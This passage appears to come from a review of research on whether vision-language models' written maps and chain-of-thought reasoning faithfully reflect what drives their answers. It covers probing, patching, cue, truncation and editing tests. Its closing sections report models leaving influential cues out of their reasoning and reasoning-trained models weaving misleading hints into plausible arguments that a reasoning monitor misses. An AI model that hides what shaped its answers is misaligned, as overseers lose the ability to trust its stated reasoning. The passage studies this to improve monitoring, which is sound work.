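| 3.3–4.4 | 35% | 42% | 34% | 29% |
| 4.4–5.5 | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| 5.5–6.6 | 28% | 15% | 19% | 27% |
| 6.6–7.8 | 12% | 23% | 18% | 24% |
| 7.8–8.9 | 6% | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 8.9–10.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the decline that a model forms "a series of local world models" from a video rather than one global model. They note that this would make sense for a model that has to assemble a room from separate frames.

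Gemini did far better than random placement at short distances, about the same at around six squares, and worse beyond that. A model with no information about distant objects should still get some of those distances right by luck. Scoring worse than random placement suggests that the maps contain too few long distances, perhaps because the model draws rooms too small or bunches objects together.

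Bunching also raises the score for near objects. A program with no information about the room that placed all the objects at random within a 4×4 patch of the grid would get about 64% of the shortest distances right, the same as Gemini. It would get none right beyond 5.5 squares, where Gemini got 28% right, so bunching of this kind can't explain all of Gemini's scores. But a score of 64% on the shortest distances is not, by itself, evidence of an accurate local model.

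A global map with every object in the right relative position could produce a similar decline if the model drew it at the wrong scale. At three-quarters of the correct size, a distance of four squares becomes three and counts as correct, while a distance of eight becomes six and counts as wrong. Scores would fall from 100% at short distances to zero at long ones because the tolerance is fixed at one square, which is half the distance at two squares but only a ninth at nine.

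A fairer analysis would rescale each map to fit the true one and use maps of other rooms as the baseline. To test for local models, it would also compare pairs of objects that appear together in a frame with pairs that are equally far apart but never appear together. If the model combines frames poorly, it should do worse on the second group.

Gemini set up a coordinate system for the whole room in one of the explanations it gave after answering. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that it may build an implicit world model. Their two ways of getting a model to describe its own representation therefore suggest different conclusions, and neither involves checking the description against anything inside the model.

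### A map after every step

In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model explores three connected rooms with four objects in each. It can move to a visible object, turn, or look around, for up to 20 steps. Looking returns short descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near" in the text version, and a rendered image of the same layout in the visual version. After exploring, the model answers nine types of questions, such as which direction one object is from another or what it would see from a given spot.

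At each step, the model responds to a further prompt by writing two maps in JSON. The local map covers the objects now in view, as seen from the model's current position. The global map covers everything the model has seen so far, with its starting point as the origin. The researchers call the content of these maps the model's "spatial belief".

The main score, correctness, applies to the last global map. It averages the share of object pairs with the right direction between them, the share of objects facing the right way, and a position score:

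$$\text{position}=\frac{K}{N}\,e^{-\mathrm{RMSE}/L}$$

K is the number of objects on the map and N is the number in the scene. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the positions, and L is the root mean squared distance of the objects from the origin. Even a map that puts every object at the origin still scores e⁻¹, or about 37%, if it lists all the objects, because its RMSE equals L.

Other scores track the maps over time. "Perception" covers objects that have just come into view, and "stability" is the share of checks in which an object seen earlier is placed no worse than at the previous step. The table gives the results in percent, and its last row shows the models' scores on the questions.

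| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall correctness | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |
| Final map, position | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Final map, facing | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Perception, position | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Perception, facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
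| Questions answered | 72.0 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |

Both models wrote much better maps from text than from images. With images, they had particular trouble telling which way an object faces. Guessing among the four directions would score 25%. GPT-5.2's position score of 42.0% is only slightly higher than a map would get by placing every object at the origin, although objects the model never found also lower its score.

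Zhang and colleagues conclude from the stability scores that the models' spatial beliefs decay, with new updates overwriting positions that were once correct, but the scores could also reflect random variation between maps. Both models ran with random sampling, so two maps written from the same information can differ. If a model drew a fresh and equally noisy map each time, an object's new position would be no worse than the last about half the time, or slightly more often counting ties. GPT-5.2's score of 56.4% is close to that. Having the model write several maps at the same step would show how much they vary without new information.

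In another part of the study, the researchers moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and let the models explore again. With images, GPT-5.2's new map kept the old facing for 68.9% of the turned objects, compared with 5.5% in text. The model also had to name the objects that had changed, and its F1 score for turned objects was only 14.3%. Since the model did poorly on both the map and the separate answer, the error probably didn't arise in writing the map. The paper calls this "belief inertia", but the model may just have been unable to see which way the objects faced.

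### The case that maps lose information

Zhang and colleagues ran three tests of whether the maps reflect the models' reasoning. Given the correct map, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 95% on the questions, in text and with images. When they had to write their own map before answering, they scored slightly lower than when they answered directly. Across scenes, the correlation between map correctness and question scores was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro with images, and 0.42 and 0.47 in text.

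The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here between 17% and 42%. This makes map correctness a moderately useful guide to which scenes a model will fail on. But the correlation has several possible sources:

- A model that never enters one of the rooms will leave objects off its map and also miss questions about them, whether or not it uses a map to answer.
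- One of the nine question types asks for the coordinates of all the objects, which is nearly the same task as writing the map.
- There are only 27 questions per scene, so luck affects the question scores and lowers the correlation. The remaining 58% to 83% of the variance is therefore not a measure of what the maps leave out.

From the first two tests, Zhang and colleagues infer an "externalization gap", in which the model's internal belief is richer or more accurate than its written map. Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

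1. With a correct map in this format, the models answer almost everything, so the format can hold the necessary information and the models can use it.
2. The models do slightly better when they answer directly than when they write their own map first.
3. When a model answers directly, it uses an internal representation of the layout.
4. If the written map contained everything in that representation, writing it first would not lower the score.
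5. The internal representation must therefore contain something that the written map lacks.

The experiments support the first two statements, though the paper describes the loss in accuracy from writing a map only as slight. The experiments don't test whether direct answers come from an internal layout, or whether writing out a complete layout would avoid that loss. At least three other explanations fit the same results.

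Lee and colleagues found that asking open models for a structured format lowered their accuracy by about 4 points on text problems that involved no map. A similar drop here could slightly lower accuracy even if the map perfectly copied the model's internal representation. The effect is probably smaller for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which can reason before they write anything, but the loss to be explained is also small. As a control, the models could write an equally long JSON list about something irrelevant to the questions, such as the objects' colours.

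A map needs a definite position for all 12 objects, while most questions concern only a few. A model that is uncertain whether the lamp belongs in column 2 or column 7 must still write one of them, and that number becomes input for its answer even if it is wrong. The map loses the model's uncertainty, but this doesn't show that the model had a more accurate position for the lamp. If averaging several maps of the same scene gave a much better map, that would suggest that much of the loss comes from relying on a single sample.

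**Answers without a global map.** The model's observations are still in its context when it answers, so it can work out the direction from the chair to the lamp using the two or three observations that mention them. It may never have had a layout of all three rooms until the prompt required one. In that case, the direct answers would be better because the observations are more accurate than the written map, and the model would have no richer internal map.

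The last explanation is the hardest to rule out with prompts. Giving the model only the written map, without the observations, would show how much information the map loses relative to the observations, but not relative to anything the model represents internally.

### Reading positions from internal states

Researchers can look for a layout without asking the model to write one. In linear probing, they record the list of numbers **h** that a model computes for an object at some layer, and fit a simple formula that predicts the object's position from it:

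$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}=W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$$

Researchers then test the formula on scenes they didn't use to fit it. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

*CueClash* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-4B recovered each object's relative depth with an R² of 0.93, while the model's drawn map and its answers kept far less of the layout. This is direct evidence that a written map can omit information present inside a model.

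The probe result for Qwen3-VL-4B doesn't fully support the inference in *Theory of Space* that direct answers benefit from information the written map has lost, because Qwen3-VL-4B's answers lost that information too. The researchers also fit the probe to the true positions, so it can learn to do geometry that the model never does.

In the same paper, the researchers fit the same kind of probe to exact measurements of the flat picture and got an R² of 0.87. A more flexible method that used the measurements of every object in the scene reached 0.95. The internal states therefore held about as much information about the layout as exact measurements of the picture would provide. A model could pass that information from layer to layer without computing where things are in the room.

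An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, give a clearer case of information that a probe can decode but that helps the model little. They tested small text-only models on English multiple-choice questions about positions. On questions that required combining relations such as "A is left of B", a probe reached an R² of 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 in Llama 3 8B. Qwen answered 49.0% of the questions correctly and Llama 4.0%. Llama's score is so far below chance that it suggests most of its outputs were in the wrong form, but the probe did about as well on Llama as on Qwen.

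### Changing internal states

Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a model uses it. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, for example a photograph with a table to the left of a chair and the same photograph mirrored. They copy some of the internal states from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes from "left" to "right". If it does, those states carry information that affects the answer.

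*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers flipped a model's left–right answers by editing its internal states at the words that name the objects. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) swaps which object in the question is the target and which is the reference. Restoring the internal states at both objects' names then largely brought back the original answer. Multimodal models therefore use internal spatial information, at least for simple relations between two objects.

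A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have patched the wrong place. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing only the visual tokens of coloured squares did not reliably change the model's answer about which square was on the left. The answer changed when the patch also covered the strip of background around them, so the information about order was spread over tokens that show no object. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicts between an image and a model's prior knowledge. In nine models, patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, while patching the whole sequence had a much larger effect.

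Patching can also test whether a model has a global layout. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) used it on 11 text-only models, with questions about families, rankings and other relations. In one experiment, the model reads that Beth is Alice's daughter and that Carol is Beth's daughter. A second text differs only at the start, where Beth is Alice's mother. The researchers copied the model's internal states for the statement about Carol from the second text into the first.

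If those states recorded Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister, as in the second text. If they recorded only her link to Beth, the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter. The models' answers generally fit the granddaughter prediction, so they had mostly stored separate links and combined them when a question required it. Some results, especially on family trees, instead suggested that the models had stored the whole structure.

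This is what we would expect to find inside a model that answers without a global map. Such a model could answer many questions correctly and still have no overall layout to write down. But family relations in text differ from rooms in images, and the largest model had about 70 billion parameters, so the result makes this explanation of *Theory of Space* more plausible without confirming it.

Other models do form something like a map. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on routes through 4×4 grids, written as place names and compass directions. In the model trained on random walks, a probe could read each place's coordinates with an R² of 0.93 by the eighth layer. When the researchers erased the internal states of all the earlier direction words in the early layers, the model could no longer complete loops of four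 or more steps. When they erased them from the eighth layer on, it still completed all of these loops, so by then it no longer needed the directions.

A second model learned to find shortest routes and also reached 100% on its training task. However, its performance depended on the direction words throughout its layers, and it did badly on larger grids. Only the first model had stored its position in a form that no longer depended on the route. Neither probing nor accuracy alone would have established this difference.

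These methods require access to a model's internal states. Outside researchers don't have that access for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so they can't directly check whether those models internally represent a more detailed layout than the one they write.

### Recognising a place from another side

A behavioural test can work without a written map or access to the model's internals. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts one that doctors use to detect damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. The model sees an artificial landscape with four peaks and must pick out the same landscape from four new images. The lighting and other surface features always change, and in most trials the camera has also moved around the scene by 45° to 180°. A model that only matches pictures should succeed from the original viewpoint and fail once the camera moves.

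Frey also controls how much the wrong options resemble the right one. For two landscapes with K peaks at positions pₖ and qₖ, the difference is the average distance between matching peaks after the best possible rotation R(φ):

$$D=\min_{\phi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\bigl\lVert R(\phi)\,p_k-q_k\bigr\rVert$$

The most similar wrong option typically differs from the correct one by 6.8 metres in the hard version and 31.4 metres in an easier version. Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

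| | Same viewpoint | Camera moved, 6.8 m | Camera moved, 31.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human participant | 100% | 82% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75% | 20% | 24% |

GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape from the original viewpoint, so it could evidently detect the peaks well enough. It lost most of this ability when the camera moved. The single human participant's result shows that people can do the task, but not how well they do on average.

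Frey concludes that frontier models have a map of the landscape that is too coarse for the hard version. Gemini and GPT did much better when the options were more distinct, and nothing else in the questions changed, so they do use some information about the layout. But that information may not be a map. When the options differ by 31 metres, a model might only need to notice that the peaks are close together in one landscape and far apart in another, which is true from every side.

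The models' mistakes fit the idea of a coarse map poorly. A coarse map should lead a model to confuse the right landscape with the most similar wrong one. Across 1,092 errors, the models chose the most similar wrong option 30% of the time, slightly less than the third expected by chance, while the human participant did so in 10 of 14 errors. The 16 models together scored 15% at a camera movement of 135° and 23% at 180°. Frey suggests that they may match the options against something like a mirror image of the original, which would mislead them most at intermediate angles.

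Prompting didn't supply the missing ability. When Frey told Qwen2.5-VL-32B to imagine the peaks from directly above, it scored 23.8% on the trials with a moved camera, compared with 17.5% with the usual prompt, a difference of five questions out of 80.

A test of this kind shows what a model can do with a layout, regardless of what it would write if asked for one. It can't show what form the information takes, and a model could fail because it rotated the scene or compared the images incorrectly, not only because its representation was poor. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) also tests behaviour, but by re-rendering scenes with the objects' colours swapped and every position unchanged. Many of the models' answers changed. If the questions don't identify the objects by colour, this would suggest that the models don't keep position separate from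 appearance.

To check a written map directly, a researcher could combine these methods on one open model. They would first find the internal states that carry the lamp's position and patch them to place the lamp on the right of the room instead of the left. The patched model would then write a map in one run and answer a question about the lamp, without a map, in another. If the lamp moved on the map and the answer changed to match, both would depend on the same internal information, and the map would reflect it fairly. If only the answer changed, the map would depend on other information, even if it was accurate.

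## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Some tests of faithfulness need only a model's inputs and outputs, unlike comparing a map with the model's internal states. Researchers change the prompt, the reasoning or the image, and check whether the rest of the output changes as it should if the reasoning is faithful.

### Cues, cuts and edits

In a cue test, the researcher adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is the lamp", and looks for questions where this changes the model's answer. The cue must have influenced those answers, so reasoning that doesn't mention it is incomplete. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always listed first. They found that cues could shift a model's answers without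 appearing in its reasoning.

In a truncation test, the researcher stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer matches the one given after the full reasoning, the model didn't need the missing text to reach it. In an editing test, the researcher changes one element of the reasoning and lets the model continue from the changed text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues used both tests on text-only models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

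Cue tests check whether the written reasoning is complete, which is one of the conditions Jia and colleagues set for faithful reasoning. Truncation and editing check whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer. Reasoning can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Moving the lamp

In the example map, the chair is at [2, 3], the table at [5, 3] and the lamp at [2, 7], and the model answers that the table is nearer the chair than the lamp is. To test whether the answer depends on the map, a researcher can move the lamp to [2, 5] on the map and leave everything else, including the photograph, unchanged. The lamp is now 2 squares from the chair, while the table is still 3 squares away. A model that uses its map should change its answer from "table" to "lamp".

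With only two options, however, anything that stops the model from answering "table" will make it answer "lamp". A control edit can move the lamp two squares the other way, to [2, 9]. The lamp is then 6 squares from the chair, so the answer should stay the same. If the model switches to "lamp" equally often after both edits, it probably isn't comparing the distances on the map.

If only the first edit changes the answer, the answer depends on the lamp's coordinates. But the map may be an incomplete account of how the model reached the answer, because the model may also have used the photograph or a hint in the prompt. The test also doesn't show why the model first put the lamp at [2, 7].

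An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The photograph contradicts the edited map, so the model may have used the photograph and ignored the wrong coordinates. It might still rely on its map when the two agree. Repeating the test without the photograph would help. If the model then answers "lamp", it can use the map but gives the photograph more weight. If it still answers "table", it may be unable to compare the distances, or it may ignore the map.

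Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use cue tests instead of editing the reasoning, for two reasons. Edited text is unlike what the model would have written, so the model's response to it may be untypical. Editing also relies on the assumption that only the reasoning influences the answer, but a hidden factor may have produced both.

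### Cues in the text and in the image

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 12 multimodal models on 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, with the same cue pointing to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The textual cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. The visual cues were a hint written on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left–right arrangement. When a model's answers followed the cue, GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or not mentioning it.

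Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, were trained to reason through reinforcement learning. They acknowledged the cues much more often than the other eight, which effectively never did, even when a cue strongly affected their accuracy. Even these four acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of the box or the left–right arrangement. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so that model's true rate may be higher.

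The type of cue may matter as much as the training. On a dataset of land and water birds, where the background is often misleading, the models acknowledged using the background in 41% to 94% of cases. LLaVA-CoT, which learned to reason from worked examples, had the highest rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 70%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where blond hair is more common among women, the models acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour in at most 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use.

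Gender also had much less influence than the background, so the two rates are hard to compare. Accuracy differed by at most 10 points between faces that fit the pattern and faces that didn't, while the gap for the birds reached 64 points. The two groups of faces also contain different photographs, so some of the gap between them may come from one group having harder images.

The pattern was similar for text-only questions. Models trained to reason mentioned obvious cues somewhat more often than other models did, but they rarely mentioned that the right answer had come first in every worked example.

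In some outputs, the reasoning contradicted the answer. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so they can be a warning sign even when the model never mentions the cue. They were less common with visual cues, which models also mentioned least.

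### Removing an object from the image

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes evidence instead of adding a cue. Software erases one object from an image, and the model answers the same question about both versions. If p and p′ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the change, the shift is

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-p'_k|$$

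which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model moves entirely from one answer to another. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when its removal causes a large shift. The test measures this as a correlation, with 0 meaning no relation.

The test covered eight open models and about 5,300 pairs of images from two datasets. The average correlations were 0.200 and 0.129 when the models reasoned before answering, and higher, at 0.303 and 0.264, when they answered first and explained afterwards. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it, so this test measures whether the text mentions relevant evidence, not whether the answer depends on the text.

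Random variation may account for part of the difference. As a control, the software processed 500 images without removing anything. Qwen3.5-9B's preferred answer changed in 8.0% of these cases when it reasoned first and in 3.6% when it answered first. Shifts unrelated to the removed object weaken the correlation, and reasoning first seems to produce more of them.

### Perception steps that the image doesn't support

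A model can also write false statements about an image and still answer correctly. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in four 7-billion-parameter models trained to reason. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each sentence as perception (a description of the image) or reasoning, and marked the perception sentences that the image didn't support. The unsupported sentences made up 6.9% to 22.0% of all perception sentences, depending on the model and benchmark.

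The researchers call a supported sentence "visually faithful", but this doesn't mean the sentence reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may answer wrongly because it wrote a false sentence about the lamp, or it may write a true sentence that has no effect on its answer.

The judge was much better at identifying perception sentences than at checking them. On 300 samples, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.93 for the first task and 0.69 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators were the paper's authors.

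Another experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A separate model looked for the first unsupported sentence, and the original model then rewrote that sentence and continued from it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the unsupported share on one benchmark fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and answer accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the unsupported share fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. The benchmark has only 300 questions, so the changes amount to 14 more right answers with Claude and 9 fewer with Qwen. If false descriptions had been a major cause of wrong answers, both repairs should have raised accuracy.

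Results on other benchmarks and models were mostly positive. The largest gain was on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%. But the detector gives the weaker model information about where it went wrong, so part of the gain may come from that help.

### When models settle on an answer

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports truncation tests on 18 models, six of them trained to reason. The researchers prompted each model to write at most five steps, each labelled "Reasoning:", and then an answer. After each step, they inserted "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option.

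Models often favoured their final answer before the first reasoning step or within the first few, and later steps mostly raised their confidence in it. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, cutting the reasoning short had little effect on the accuracy of models without special reasoning training, but models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as more of their steps were kept.

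The written steps still changed many answers. The table compares the immediate and final answers to 436 MathVerse problems for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. In the image-only version of the problems, the question is part of the picture.

| Model and problem version | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 |
| Instruct, image only | 106 | 47 | 146 | 137 |
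| Thinking, full text | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 |
| Thinking, image only | 92 | 16 | 162 | 166 |

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues define net gain as the share of initially wrong answers that became right, minus the share of initially right answers that became wrong. For the Instruct model with full text, it is

$$\frac{96}{164}-\frac{30}{272}\approx 0.48$$

It is about 0.21 for the same model with images only. The paper reports that models without reasoning training generally gained most in the image-only version, but this model shows the opposite.

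The Thinking model gave 127 right answers when it answered immediately and 307 when it had the full text of its reasoning. Its immediate answers were close to chance, probably because it was trained to reason first. For this model, the answer depends on the written reasoning in many cases.

The template might itself cause early commitment by limiting the model to a few short steps. To check, the researchers repeated the test on four models with no limit on the number or length of steps. They recorded the first step after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed, where step 0 is the point before any reasoning.

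| Model | Right answers, median | Right answers, mean | Wrong answers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 6 | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B Instruct | 0 | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B Thinking | 0 | 2.00 | 2.31 |

The paper concludes that the template doesn't explain early commitment. That conclusion fits three of the models, but Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking settled on at least half of its right answers at step 6 or later, and the template allows only five steps. A required format may therefore cut some models' reasoning short.

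Early commitment also doesn't prove that the later text is irrelevant. A model may keep its first answer because the reasoning confirmed it, and different reasoning might have changed it. An editing test can check this.

### Editing checklists, queries and traces

It is often unclear what answer should follow from an edited piece of free-form reasoning. Structured content makes this easier when a fixed rule leads from the structure to the answer, as with the distances on the chair map. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used four text-only tasks with such a rule:

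- In chemistry grading, the model marks items on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
- In fact-checking, the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions determine the verdict.
- In checking claims about tables, the model writes a database-style query whose result is the verdict.
- In predicting a program's output, the model writes out the value of each variable line by line.

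The researchers let each of 12 models write its own structure and answer, with any built-in thinking mode off. They then introduced an error into each correct structure and corrected each wrong one. They presented the changed structure as the start of the model's own response, with the original question still in the prompt, and let the model write only the answer. In one case, a checklist had seven true items and the model gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, the model gave a 6, which matched the changed checklist.

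The table gives simple averages of the 12 models' scores. The first column is the share of answers that matched the model's original structure, the second is the share that matched the changed one, and the third is the share of cases in which both did.

| Task | Matched original | Matched changed | Matched both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
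| Table query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and third columns, which averages 18, 24, 7 and 24 points for the four tasks. They conclude that the structures influence models' answers as context, but that models don't reliably base their answers on them.

Calculation errors alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose a model bases every answer on its checklist but adds up the items correctly only 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will be right both times in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, a gap of 21 points. The drop from the first column to the second is a better measure of whether models ignore changes. That drop is only 5 points for the grading checklists, and for the table queries the models followed the changed structure more often than their own.

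The program traces give much stronger evidence that some models bypass the structure. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched the changed trace only 17%. Calculation errors are unlikely to explain the gap, since the final step is much the same with either trace. The function and its input were still in the prompt, so the model could work out the real output without the trace. A multimodal model with a photograph in its context can ignore a changed map in the same way, and a more capable model may do so more often.

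Models also tended to follow introduced errors more often than corrections. However, the two groups contain different questions, because corrections apply only where the model's own structure was wrong. Those questions are probably harder.

Telling the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth had inconsistent effects. With Qwen3-8B, the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure both before and after it was changed rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training on pairs of responses, one that followed the changed structure and one that ignored it, raised the share to 73% on grading. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share at 29%. A model that answers accurately and agrees with its original structure may therefore still not respond when that structure is corrected.

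### Changing the intermediate content of multimodal models

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, replaced a whole structure instead of one element. Their fine-tuned multimodal model answers questions about a route through several rooms, using a scene graph as its memory of what it saw. The researchers gave it the graph from a different route and counted how many answers changed. The model did not write the graph itself, so the test measures only whether it uses a structure it is given.

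When each object in the graph had its own input token, accuracy on route questions rose by 8.3 points, and the swap confirmed that the gain came from the graph. But when the same facts were available as text, the model did not use the graph. A map written from a photograph is similarly redundant, because the model can get the same facts from the image.

*Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) studies models that alternate between written reasoning and internally generated visual representations. The researchers removed each kind of content in turn and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its answer. Removing the text had a larger effect (0.59) than removing the visual content (0.87), on a scale where lower numbers mean larger effects. They kept the closing sentences, which often state the answer, because the test might otherwise have mainly measured the loss of a sentence such as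 "Therefore, the answer is B". A test that edits a map needs the same precaution, because the model may copy an answer it has already written below the coordinates.

To run such tests on many questions, researchers need to know the answer that each changed structure implies. *VICO* (2026) computes these answers for CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered objects, by editing an image's scene graph and running each question's small program on the result. If an edit turns one red cube blue, the program for counting red cubes returns a count one lower. *VICO* then renders a new training image that matches the edited graph. A faithfulness test would instead keep the old image and put the edited graph in the model's response.

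### Letting a program compute the answer

A developer can have a program, instead of the model, compute the final answer from the structure. For the chair map, the program would calculate both distances and return the nearer object. Moving the lamp to [2, 5] would then always change the answer to "lamp".

Somov and colleagues tested this arrangement with eight models. Each model had to pass its structure to a tool, which computed the grade or verdict in the model's place. The gap between matching the original structure and matching both fell below 3 points in most cases. Some small models still had larger gaps on the grading task, including 26 points for Gemma-2 2B, because they didn't always copy the checklist correctly.

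The paper attributes much of the original gap to difficulty with the calculation, but attributes the gap on program traces to models bypassing the trace. With the tool, the model no longer has to calculate anything and has little opportunity to answer from the original question, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two problems was responsible.

For the answer to depend on the written reasoning, the program must do more than check or accompany the model's work. In *Map2Thought*, the model wrote out a distance calculation and then answered with a different figure. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) translates written statements about spatial relations into code so that a program can check each one. Checking makes false steps easier to find, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the true ones.

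Computing the answer with a program also doesn't improve the model's reading of the image. With Cao and colleagues' physics engine, Qwen3.5-27B answered nearly every question correctly from correct maps, but fewer than half from maps it had drawn itself. If the model mistakenly puts the lamp at [2, 5], the program's answer will be wrong even though its calculation is correct.

A misleading cue can also affect the coordinates the model writes. Suppose the prompt suggests that the lamp is nearer, and the model writes [2, 5] instead of [2, 7]. The map completely determines the answer, so every edit to it will have the expected effect. But the cue still decided the result, and the JSON contains no sign of this. To detect it, a cue test has to compare the coordinates the model writes with and without the suggestion.

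### What unfaithful reasoning can still reveal

Reasoning that omits a cause of the answer may still help a reader detect that something went wrong. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this on maths problems shown entirely in an image. They added a misleading text hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given a certain answer, and used only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. Three of the four kinds of hint consistently moved answers towards the wrong option.

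A second model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then read the reasoning. In one condition, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was told nothing about hints and judged whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image.

In one case, the hint was a claim that the model had bribed a staff member to reveal the exam solution and that the answer was D. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never mentioned this. It calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose D, which was 90°. The monitor looking for the hint concluded that the model had ignored it. The monitor that had no information about the hint concluded that the answer wasn't based on the image, because it didn't follow from the calculation. The second approach generally worked better for the two Qwen2.5-VL models in the test.

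The result was reversed for the two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason. They mentioned hints more often, which helped the monitor that was looking for hints. But in their long, fluent reasoning, they often worked the hint into a plausible argument about the image, and the monitor without advance knowledge of the hint was more likely to miss its influence. This seriously limits monitoring in practice, because a developer usually doesn't know which misleading cue to look for.

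A map can also be informative without being faithful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the quality of a model's maps predicted moderately well which scenes it would fail on. A program can also compare the answer a map implies with the answer the model gives and flag mismatches for someone to check, although a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.
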